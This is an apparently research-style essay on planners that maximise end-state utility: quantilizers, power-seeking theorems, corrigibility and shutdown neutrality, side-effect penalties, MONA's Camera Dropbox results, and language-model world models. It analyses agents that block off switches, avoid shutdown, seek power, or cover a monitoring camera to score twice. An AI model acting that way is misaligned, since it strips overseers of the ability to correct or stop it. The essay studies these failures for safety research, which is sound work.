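Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the data's limit only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$, and a larger budget risks optimising errors. This form fitted the experiments closely ($R^2$ of 97–99%), with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates uses a budget of roughly $\ln N$, so the number of candidates can grow about as fast as $M$.

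### Planning with several utilities

A designer who is unsure of the right utility can give the planner several candidates with probabilities. Suppose a robot can cross a room directly, which breaks a vase, or take a detour that costs 2. There is a 90% chance that nobody cares about the vase and a 10% chance that it is worth 50. The direct route has an expected cost of 5, so the robot takes the detour. If it can ask the owner at a cost of 1, it does better still, with an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. (A planner that scores only fixed action sequences would miss this option.)

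If the system can't learn more, this method has all the problems described above, because a weighted average of utilities is itself a single fixed utility. The average doesn't protect the vase if none of the candidates includes it. The candidates also need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by 100 gives it 100 times as much influence on the average without changing the preferences it represents. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues more generally against giving advanced AI systems a utility function, citing impossibility theorems from ethics about objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

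*Worst-case choice* rates each plan by its lowest score under any candidate utility function. The robot takes the detour even if the chance that the vase matters is one in a million. This method needs no probabilities, but one far-fetched candidate can determine the choice, and with enough candidates every active plan scores terribly under at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy, the best worst-case policy is to switch the system off immediately.

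### Sampling from ordinary plans

A *quantilizer* limits how hard the planner optimises. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). It starts from a distribution $D$ of ordinary plans, such as those people have demonstrated, ranks them by $\hat U$, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan is then more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$, so

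$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{\text{expected harm of ordinary plans}}{q}$$

for any harm that $\hat U$ ignores. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 does 1,000 units of unnoticed damage, an average of 0.1 per plan. Sampling from the top 10% gives an expected damage of at most 1, and sampling from the top 1% at most 10. A maximiser that ranks the harmful plan first does the full 1,000.

A quantilizer's limit on how much more likely any plan can become is a stronger restriction than a penalty on KL divergence, which many developers use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the probability that an ordinary plan scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, a heavy tail. Raising the probability of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds about 200 to the average score. It makes those plans 100 million times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.002,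 about a hundredth of the divergence from choosing the better of two random plans. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would make no plan more than 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that heavy-tailed errors allow arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility.

Picking the best of $N$ sampled plans has a similar limit, because no plan becomes more than $N$ times as likely. A planner that takes the best of 100 proposals from a trained network, as CriticJEPA can, therefore has the same cap on harm relative to the network's proposals as a 1% quantilizer. Gradient steps remove the cap because they can lead to plans the network would never propose.

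Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing gives a better guarantee than imitation or maximisation. It does if the part of true utility missing from $\hat U$ can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If that part can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee. If both the harm and the good are unlimited, only imitation gives a guarantee.

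Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. The quantilizers beat a maximiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only on a hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from and how to choose $q$, since lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize. Forethought considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Quantilizing each action separately also weakens the limit on how much more likely a plan can become. With $q = 0.1$ at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The planner should therefore sample whole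 plans, which works only if good plans are reasonably common among the ordinary ones.

### Aiming for a target

*Aspiration-based* planners look for a way to meet a target value or range for expected utility, set by the user, instead of maximising it. The parcel robot's three plans scored 70 (ramp), 75 (corridor) and 60 (lift). To achieve an expected 66, it could take the ramp with probability 0.6 and the lift otherwise, or the corridor with probability 0.4 and the lift otherwise. The first option breaks the parcel 18% of the time, and the second never does. Because many plans meet the target, the planner can choose among them using other criteria, such as low variance or little change to the surroundings.

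For a sequence of actions, the planner first works backwards to find the lowest and highest expected utility it can achieve from each state. At each step it picks one action that can meet or undershoot the target and another that can meet or overshoot it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that their expected utilities average to the target. It then adjusts the target to the range available in the next state. If the world model is right and the original target was achievable, the plan's expected utility equals that original target exactly.

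However, a plan can meet a target on average and still produce extreme outcomes. A heating system could average 21 °C by choosing at random between 0 °C and 42 °C. Drastic plans that hit the target also qualify as readily as mild ones, so safety depends on the extra criteria. Optimising those criteria too hard could exploit their errors. To compute the achievable range, the planner must also work out what a maximiser would do.

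The main benefit is that the planner can avoid the scores where errors dominate. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad plans, 69% of plans scoring between 1 and 2 are good, compared with 6% of plans scoring above 4. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are distributed can't calculate the best range. They can estimate it by executing a sample of plans at each score level, at least for levels that ordinary plans reach.

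## What a utility on end states leaves out

Even with the right utility function and an exact world model, a terminal-utility planner gives the same score to any two plans that end in the same state. If plans $a$ and $b$ lead to each possible end state with the same probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U(s_H) \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[U(s_H) \mid b]$$

whatever happens on the way. This holds for every choice of $U$.

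Suppose the parcel robot can reach the office by driving through a flower bed or around it. A gardener replants any crushed tulips during the afternoon, and the planner scores the state of the world at six o'clock. Both routes lead to the same state by then, with the parcel at the office and the bed in bloom. Driving through the bed gives the gardener an extra hour of work, but no function of the six o'clock state can reflect that. If that route delivers the parcel 99% of the time and the other 97%, it scores 99 points against 97, and the robot drives over the tulips.

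If the tulips are still crushed at six, the end states differ. A utility function that subtracts 10 points for a ruined bed lowers the direct route's score to 89, so the robot goes around the bed. But this works only if the state description includes the bed. A planner that compares its last predicted camera image with a goal picture of the office door still prefers the direct route, because neither image shows the flowers. Even the temporary damage could have counted if the planner had scored the state at noon, before the replanting.

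### Recording the route in the end state

One defence of end-state utilities is that real end states contain traces of what led to them, such as tyre marks, a receipt for new bulbs and a gardener's memory. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *consequentialism and corrigibility* imagines a logbook that records every event. A utility on the logbook's final contents can give a higher or lower score for anything that happened earlier.

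Mathematically, this defence is right. Let $m_t$ be the number of tulips crushed so far and $c(s_t, a_t)$ the number crushed at step $t$. The planner can add $m_t$ to the state and update it at each step:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + c(s_t, a_t), \qquad U'(s_H, m_H) = U(s_H) - \lambda\, m_H$$

The new utility $U'$ depends only on the enlarged end state, but it ranks plans exactly as if each tulip incurred a penalty of $\lambda$ along the way. If the state includes the whole history, any preference about routes can be written as a utility on end states.

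Adding a record of past events to the state gives the model more to predict. One counter adds little, but a yes/no record for each of 20 kinds of event can multiply the number of distinct states by $2^{20}$, or about a million. In a latent space of LeWorldModel's size, storing the starting state and all 25 predictions of a plan takes 26 × 192 = 4,992 numbers, instead of 192 for the final state alone. A single camera frame at the office also doesn't show how many tulips have been crushed, so the developer needs a separate detector, which makes its own errors. Someone also has to list the events to record, and if they don't think of cats, the state won't show that a cat was frightened.

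The location of the record also matters. If the robot can alter a physical logbook, a plan that crushes the tulips and erases the entry gets a perfect score. If nobody can alter the logbook, Byrnes thinks it is more helpful to describe the system as having preferences about history, with the logbook as a detail of the design. A counter inside the planner's own program avoids this tampering, since no action in a rollout can reset it. But if the detector works from predicted images, a plan that points the camera away from the bed will still appear harmless.

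Byrnes also considers an extreme version of the defence. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the exact positions and motions of all the atoms at six o'clock determine everything that happened earlier. So a utility on exact end states could express any preference about the past, but it would be far too complicated for anyone to write down.

### Why many utilities favour the same branch

Leaving out the route would matter less if planners with different utilities took unrelated routes. There is an argument that they tend to take similar ones, which keep options open and gather resources. Suppose the gardener is about to switch the robot off, and the robot can either allow this or drive away:

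```
start ──┬── switched off ───── parcel in the yard
        └── stays on ──┬────── parcel at the office
                       └────── parcel at the depot
```

There are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. The yard is best in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With ten end states on the lower branch, staying on is better for 91% of assignments, and with 1,000 it is better for 99.9%. A planner can therefore choose to stay on without any drive to survive, because its best end state is usually on the larger branch.

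*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for agents that collect a reward in every state. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. If one branch contains a copy of the other's options, then under certain conditions at least as many functions in the set favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs each function that favours the smaller branch with a different one that favours the larger. In the example, swapping the utilities of the yard and the office turns each assignment that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. The two assignments in which the depot is best are left unpaired, so a majority favours staying on.

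They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of acting optimally. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead stay put or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

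Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. This tendency can also prevent damage. Their results suggest that an optimal agent will usually avoid breaking a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The same would apply to a flower bed that nobody can replant.

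The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and perfectly optimal behaviour. The paper's claim that agents will gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. The paper also includes an environment in which moving to the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, which includes terminal-utility planners. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies such planners directly, using decision trees with utilities only on the final outcomes. If position A offers every probability distribution over outcomes that position B offers, plus some more, an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely to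 choose A than B. If the extra distributions extend the range in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival, free information and all-purpose resources such as money roughly fit these descriptions.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents will choose. Suppose that position A lets an agent rule out one of four possible outcomes and makes the other three equally likely, while position B lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, position A is better, with an expected utility of 1 compared with 5/6 for B. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, position B is better, with 1/2 compared with 1/3 for A. Tarsney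 concludes that the theory that agents seek power may predict little in a world with many competing powers. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would be useful under almost any utility function.

The planning horizon also limits the tendency. Options that remain open after $s_H$ add nothing to a pure terminal utility, so a planner that looks 25 steps ahead gains little from controlling the building. Byrnes similarly contrasts preferences about the world in ten years, which would almost certainly lead an optimal agent to seek power, with preferences about the next five seconds.

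### Trained utilities are not random

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals little about how it will behave. Suppose a person assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, and −100, −150 and −500 to robbing, blackmailing and murdering her. A crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle these values, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being a criminal. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others.

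Thorstad also questions how to count the states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, then the agent reaches 100 of the 102 end states in the example through the off switch, and going there is better under 98% of shufflings. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, designers can therefore easily fix shutdown avoidance by adding Dreamland. But if they are a poor guide because an agent would value all 100 states about equally, then the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

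This is a serious problem for arguments that rest on counting, but it doesn't affect a simpler one. A robot whose utility is the number of parcels delivered will rate Dreamland low, however many states Dreamland has, because nearly any task in the outside world is easier to finish while switched on. Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

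*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) accepts that trained goals aren't random. It considers only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and argues that under some assumptions power-seeking incentives still apply in new situations. For example, if no training run involved the off switch, many utility functions fit the training data equally well but rate being off very differently. Thorstad expects systems trained on broad data to generalise better than the simple agents in published examples of misgeneralised goals. That may be right, but a system can know what people want without using that knowledge to score plans.

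### Preferences about more than the future

AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change its goals and doesn't try to cause either. An end-state utility makes corrigibility difficult. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of parcels it has delivered by six o'clock. At noon it has delivered three, and the gardener wants to switch it off. If it blocks the switch, it will reach eight by six instead of staying at three, so blocking has the higher utility even though the utility function doesn't mention switches.

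A designer could add a bonus of 5 for being off, which makes the scores equal. But if one more parcel arrives for the afternoon, staying on is worth 9 and the robot blocks the switch. If someone cancels a parcel, staying on is worth 7 and the robot does better by getting itself switched off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites two theorems whose general lesson is that, under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down.

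Byrnes suspects that corrigibility conflicts with having preferences only about future states. "Humans will eventually wind up in control" describes a future state, and a plan that disempowers people for ten years and then hands back control satisfies it. "Humans will remain in control" rules that plan out. Byrnes proposes that an AI system rate each plan both on its goal and on how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, and combine the two ratings. A plan to remove the preference for human control would rate poorly on control, which gives the system a reason to keep that preference.

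One commenter objects that a search for plans that work will also find plans that fool whatever recognises human control. Byrnes replies that the concept of human control is part of the system's own motivation, and compares the system to a person who wants to save the rainforest and would turn down a machine that only made them believe they had saved it. This doesn't seem to settle the objection, because a search can find plans that a learned score overrates even if the system has no motive to deceive. Byrnes does concede that the concept could break down in unfamiliar situations, and calls this an open problem. Also, if the planner simply adds the ratings together, enough parcels can outweigh a loss of human control.

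Another concern is that a system with both kinds of preference will achieve less than one that cares only about end states. Byrnes points out that humans have both kinds and still invented rocket engines.

### Neutrality about when the run ends

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. The robot would prefer eight parcels to seven on a day that ends at six, and three to two on a day that ends at noon. It would have no preference between any day that ends at noon and any day that ends at six, however good or bad either is. In Thornley's usage, lacking a preference between two options means choosing between them at random.

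No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the three-parcel noon day the same value as both six o'clock days, while giving the eight-parcel six o'clock day a higher value than the seven-parcel one. So a planner that maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(s_H)]$ can't satisfy POST, even if its state records the time of shutdown.

Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose blocking the switch takes long enough to cost the robot one delivery:

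| Plan | Parcels if the day ends at noon | Parcels if it ends at six | Chance of ending at noon | Expected parcels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Block the switch first | 2 | 7 | 10% | 6.5 |

An ordinary planner blocks the off switch, while a neutral one compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time, noon with noon and six with six. Working normally does better in both comparisons. The argument doesn't depend on the agent having good goals, so it would apply equally to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

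To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It can then vary the length only by choosing at random. Thornley reports that this worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

One worry is that the agent will also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. The reply is that every realistic plan leaves some chance of each length, so the agent compares mixtures of lengths, and under Neutrality+ it should not give anything up to change the mixture. Another objection is that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to bad trades, such as swapping an eight-parcel day for a noon day and then the noon day for a seven-parcel day. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. But many of the planners described earlier start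 a new search after every few actions, so they would need some way to commit to a plan.

Even a neutral agent may resist shutdown as a side effect of doing something useful. If removing the stop-signal receiver makes the robot lighter, so that it delivers four parcels by noon or nine by six, then under Neutrality+ the robot will prefer to remove it. The proposal also covers only shutdown, while full corrigibility also includes accepting changes to the system's goals and repairing a broken off switch. Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align an agent fully or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

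### Running costs and hard constraints

Instead of adding a counter to the state, a developer can subtract a running cost from the end-state utility. Running costs helped planners reach their goals in several tests described earlier, but here the running cost protects the tulips. If the direct route crushes ten tulips and each one subtracts a point, the route's score falls from 99 to 89 and the robot goes round, even if the gardener replants the bed. But a valuable enough parcel can outweigh this penalty. For a parcel worth 1,000 points, the direct route scores 990 − 10 = 980 and the detour 970, so the robot crushes the tulips.

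A *hard constraint* rules out a plan regardless of its utility. The planner might discard every plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of entering the bed, much as a chess program excludes illegal moves. But if ice raises the risk to 2% on every route, no plan qualifies and the robot needs a fallback. The constraint also stops the robot from crossing the bed to help an injured gardener.

Model errors can defeat the constraint too. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans each have a true risk of 2%, and the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 23 of the plans will appear to be under the 1% limit, and the planner will choose one of them. Both methods, like the counter in the state, also protect only what someone has listed.

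### Penalties for side effects

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to do without a list. It penalises the robot for making states of the world harder to reach:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(0,\ R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s)\right)$$

Here $R(x, s)$ measures how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 to 1. The current state is $s_t$, and $s'_t$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. Suppose nobody will replant the bed, and four of the ten possible states of the yard have tulips in them. Crushing the tulips makes those four unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. With a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty, the direct route scores $99 - 0.4\beta$ and the detour scores 97, so the robot takes the detour only if $\beta$ is above 5.

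*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli described in 2020, measures changes in the robot's ability to pursue a set of $N$ other goals:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lvert Q_i(s_t, a_t) - Q_i(s_t, \varnothing)\right\rvert$$

$Q_i$ is how well the robot could achieve goal $i$ after taking an action, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The absolute value makes gains count as well as losses. If picking up a master key raises the robot's ability from 0.2 to 0.8 on five goals out of ten, the penalty is 0.3, so attainable utility preservation discourages gathering power. Relative reachability mainly discourages irreversible damage, and it adds no penalty for the key because no state becomes harder to reach.

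Neither penalty does much to discourage temporary harm. If the gardener is sure to replant the bed, all the states with tulips remain reachable and the lost hour barely adds to the penalty. The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the yard's starting state, the robot can lower its penalty by stopping the gardener from digging up old tulips. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may have a reason to undo the good it has done, because preventing an accident is also a departure from the baseline. The penalty also depends on which states or goals the designer counts. Adding 9,990 irrelevant states to the ten in the example shrinks it from 0.4 to 0.0004.

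Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build on both ideas but measure what people can do, and make this the AI system's objective. A person's power in state $s$, in bits, is

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s, g)^2$$

where $V(s, g)$ is the probability that the person could achieve goal $g$ if they tried. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance at each of four outcomes, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

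The objective adds up $-2^{-W}$ over everyone. Reducing one person from 1 bit of power to 0 lowers the total by 0.5, and raising someone else who already has 1 bit always adds less than 0.5, so giving that person more power can't make up for taking away another's last choice. The objective also counts power at every moment, with less weight on later moments. A plan that disempowers people and later restores their control therefore scores worse than one that leaves them in control throughout, other things being equal. The method needs a good model of the world and of how people make decisions. To limit the damage from errors, Heitzig and Potham recommend only soft maximisation, in which better actions are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be.

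### Approval at each step

People can also judge the steps themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduce a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, \text{Approval}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

over a short horizon $h$, which can be a single step. The overseer who gives the approval looks further ahead and considers where each action is likely to lead. An overseer could therefore disapprove of driving into the flower bed even if the tulips will have recovered by six, and nobody would have to list tulips in advance. The agent still learns useful behaviour, but it has no incentive to take a step that pays off only later through a trick the overseer didn't approve.

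One of their test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which the agent should score once while monitored by a camera. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the results from the original team's released data and adds small experiments with learned approval.

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
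| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval comes from a trusted calculation of where each action leads, which is possible in a small grid world but not in most real tasks. Heath replaced it with the difference between the outputs of two networks, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. The agent in the last row trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes its low success mainly to too little optimisation. Its lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to discover a trick that takes several steps.

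Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to become less safe as the overseer's approval depends more on the outcomes the agent achieves. If an overseer starts approving of a blocked camera because those runs scored well, the incentive to cheat returns. If approval depended entirely on outcomes, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who relies only on their own predictions avoids rewarding successful tricks, but the agent will then miss any good plan whose steps the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. A short horizon also doesn't protect against a trick that works within a single step, such as an action that looks good to the overseer but isn't.

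## Language-model agents that plan by predicting outcomes

A terminal-utility planner can use a language model to propose actions, predict the outcome of each, and score those outcomes. A program prompts the model for each step, then executes the action with the best score. Such a planner is easy to identify because someone wrote it as a program and its predictions and scores are available as text.

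Many agents have no such program. The model reads the situation, reasons in text and outputs an action. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes these agents as weighing an implicit set of candidate actions internally. This description is convenient for classification but doesn't show that the model contains a terminal-utility planner. A model trained on many successful examples may pick a good action because it resembles what worked before, without predicting its consequences. Written reasoning about consequences is also weak evidence of such a planner, because a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice.

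Interventions would give stronger evidence that a model plans internally. Researchers would first need to read, from the model's internal activity, the outcome it predicts for each of several actions before it chooses one. If replacing one predicted outcome with a worse one caused the model to avoid that action, and changing the goal changed which predicted outcomes it favoured, the case for an internal planner would be good. In an explicit planner, which writes out its predictions, researchers can run the same test by editing the text, as one experiment below does.

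### WebDreamer

An agent on a live website often can't undo an action, such as submitting an order, so it can't safely explore by trial and error. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced WebDreamer, which tries actions out in text first:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) proposes several actions for the current page and drops those that look irrelevant.
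2. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined result 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would be wrong. The program averages the ratings over several simulations.
4. The program executes the action with the highest average, and the process starts again from the real new page.

Averaging the score over several imagined pages estimates an expected value, which many robot planners don't compute. An "on track" rating is a forecast of later success, so the score works mostly as a terminal value function.

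On 233 tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted test websites, WebDreamer succeeded about 23% of the time, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted directly. It also did better on live websites, with 37% against 26% on 100 tasks and 25.0% against 20.2% on another 104, a difference of only five tasks in the second set. A tree search that tried actions on the test websites and reset the sites afterwards succeeded 26.2% of the time, but took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

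Looking one action ahead worked best, and the gains shrank when the model looked two or three actions ahead. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page it has only predicted. It tended to propose convenient actions that weren't available on that page, so every plan looked plausible and the scores no longer separated good plans from bad ones.

### DeLLMa

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, follow the expected-utility rule more literally. Their system handles single decisions, such as which fruit a farmer should plant:

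1. The model lists unknown factors that affect the result, such as weather and demand, with a few possible values for each.
2. It labels each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the labels to probabilities and draws a sample of possible states, treating the factors as independent.
3. The program pairs every sampled state with every action, and the model ranks these pairs in small batches.
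4. The program turns the rankings into utilities, averages them for each action and picks the highest.

For the last step it fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numbers. The model gives each outcome $i$ a utility $u_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

These utilities measure how reliably the language model ranks one outcome above another, which can differ from how much better the first outcome is. Suppose three outcomes earn the farmer 100, 99 and 0, and the model always ranks them in that order. If the fit gives every comparison equal weight, it places 99 halfway between the other two. A crop that earns 100 or 0 with equal probability then has the same expected utility as one that always earns 99, although the first crop's expected revenue is 50.

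With GPT-4, DeLLMa chose the best fruit in 73.3% of 120 decisions, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in 33.3% when asked directly. On a similar test with stocks, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%. These tests are smaller than they look, because the 120 fruit decisions are all the possible menus of two or more from the same seven fruits, judged on one year's prices and yields. Picking the best fruit overall whenever it was on the menu would be enough to get at least 63 of them right. The stock test likewise uses seven stocks and a single month.

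The probabilities also mattered less than you would expect from the design. In a smaller run with GPT-4, treating every value of every factor as equally likely lowered accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two decisions. Most of the benefit in that run seems to come from making the model compare specific outcomes.

### How well language models predict the next state

Language models predict an environment's next response much more accurately after training on recorded interactions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models predicted the response exactly. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and 57% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 99.9% and 79% after training on recordings. *Reinforcement World Model Learning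 for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld under a different measure of accuracy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this kind of training to seven domains, including web browsers and phones.

Predictions become less accurate over longer plans. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) measured this in CEO-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated company. The accuracy score covers cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues, and a perfect score is 100.

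| Steps ahead | GPT-5.2 | Assuming nothing changes | Trained model, step by step | Trained model, all steps at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.7 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 74.6 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 59.2 | 72.2 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.2 predicts one step ahead hardly better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes, so a score above 90 is less impressive than it sounds. The model in the last column lists the changes that each action would cause, and a program applies them to the starting state. Part of this model's advantage comes from extra training. The average gap between the two trained models was 3.1 points when they were trained the same way.

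The researchers also added a false loss of $5,000 a week to the starting state. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 8 to 14 points at every distance, because the error carried over from each prediction to the next. The other model's score fell by 1.7 points on average and by almost nothing at ten steps.

A planner also needs predictions that change with the plan. The team branched one company's history into three futures with different actions, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and asked models to predict each one. Two trained models that worked from the raw history were slightly worse at matching the correct future than a forecaster that couldn't see which actions the company would take. Such a model can score well on average and still be useless for choosing between plans. The predictions of the model that predicted all steps at once did change with the actions, but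 the team hasn't tested whether this improves planning.

Models have had more trouble predicting outcomes in physical settings. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that frontier models performed near chance on multi-step prediction in ENACT, an embodied test on which people were highly accurate.

Some prediction errors come from missing facts that reasoning can't supply, such as the contents of a customer record the model hasn't read. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulating model query the real system through read-only tools before it predicts. The customer record may point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception that decides the outcome. If each of three lookups can point to any of ten items, a model that uses each result to choose the next read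 needs at most four reads, while one that has to choose all its reads in advance may need to cover close to 1,000 paths.

Their test covered customer service, everyday apps and office work, with models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the agent simulated one complete plan and then executed it, its average success rate was 48% with lookups and 13% with a fixed-prompt simulator. Choosing the best of 16 simulated plans raised these rates to 67% and 23%, so the extra candidates added about half as many percentage points when the predictions were poor. Testing the candidates in the real environment still gave better results, but the gap narrowed when the simulator combined several predictions of each response.

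### Does the prediction do the work?

WebDreamer did much worse when Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and scored the actions alone, which suggests that the benefit comes from prediction. But removing the simulation also removes text about each action. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) separated the effect of prediction from that of the added text by keeping a similar planner fixed and changing only the text. They used 1,590 single decisions in ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions, and 134 full games. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

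| Text attached to each action | Correct single decisions | Games completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Its simulations, attached to the wrong actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| A reminder of what it last saw there | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The true outcome | 93.8% | 88.8% |

The model used the text when scoring, since true outcomes raised its accuracy and misplaced simulations lowered it. Its own simulations changed nothing at a single decision because they mostly repeated information it already had. Chen and Chen found the same pattern in the two other models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B.

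A simulation can also make a bad action look good. In one case, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B was already at a bin where it had just found the CD it needed. The model rated taking the CD 7.34 and going to the bin 6.82. It then simulated going to the bin and finding the CD, which raised the rating of this useless move to 7.47 and made it the top-rated action. With the true response, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04. The model's simulations described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. Its accuracy was 67.7% with no simulations, 66.5% with its own and 72.6% with ones written by Qwen3.8-27B, so a simulation does help when it contains information the scorer lacks.

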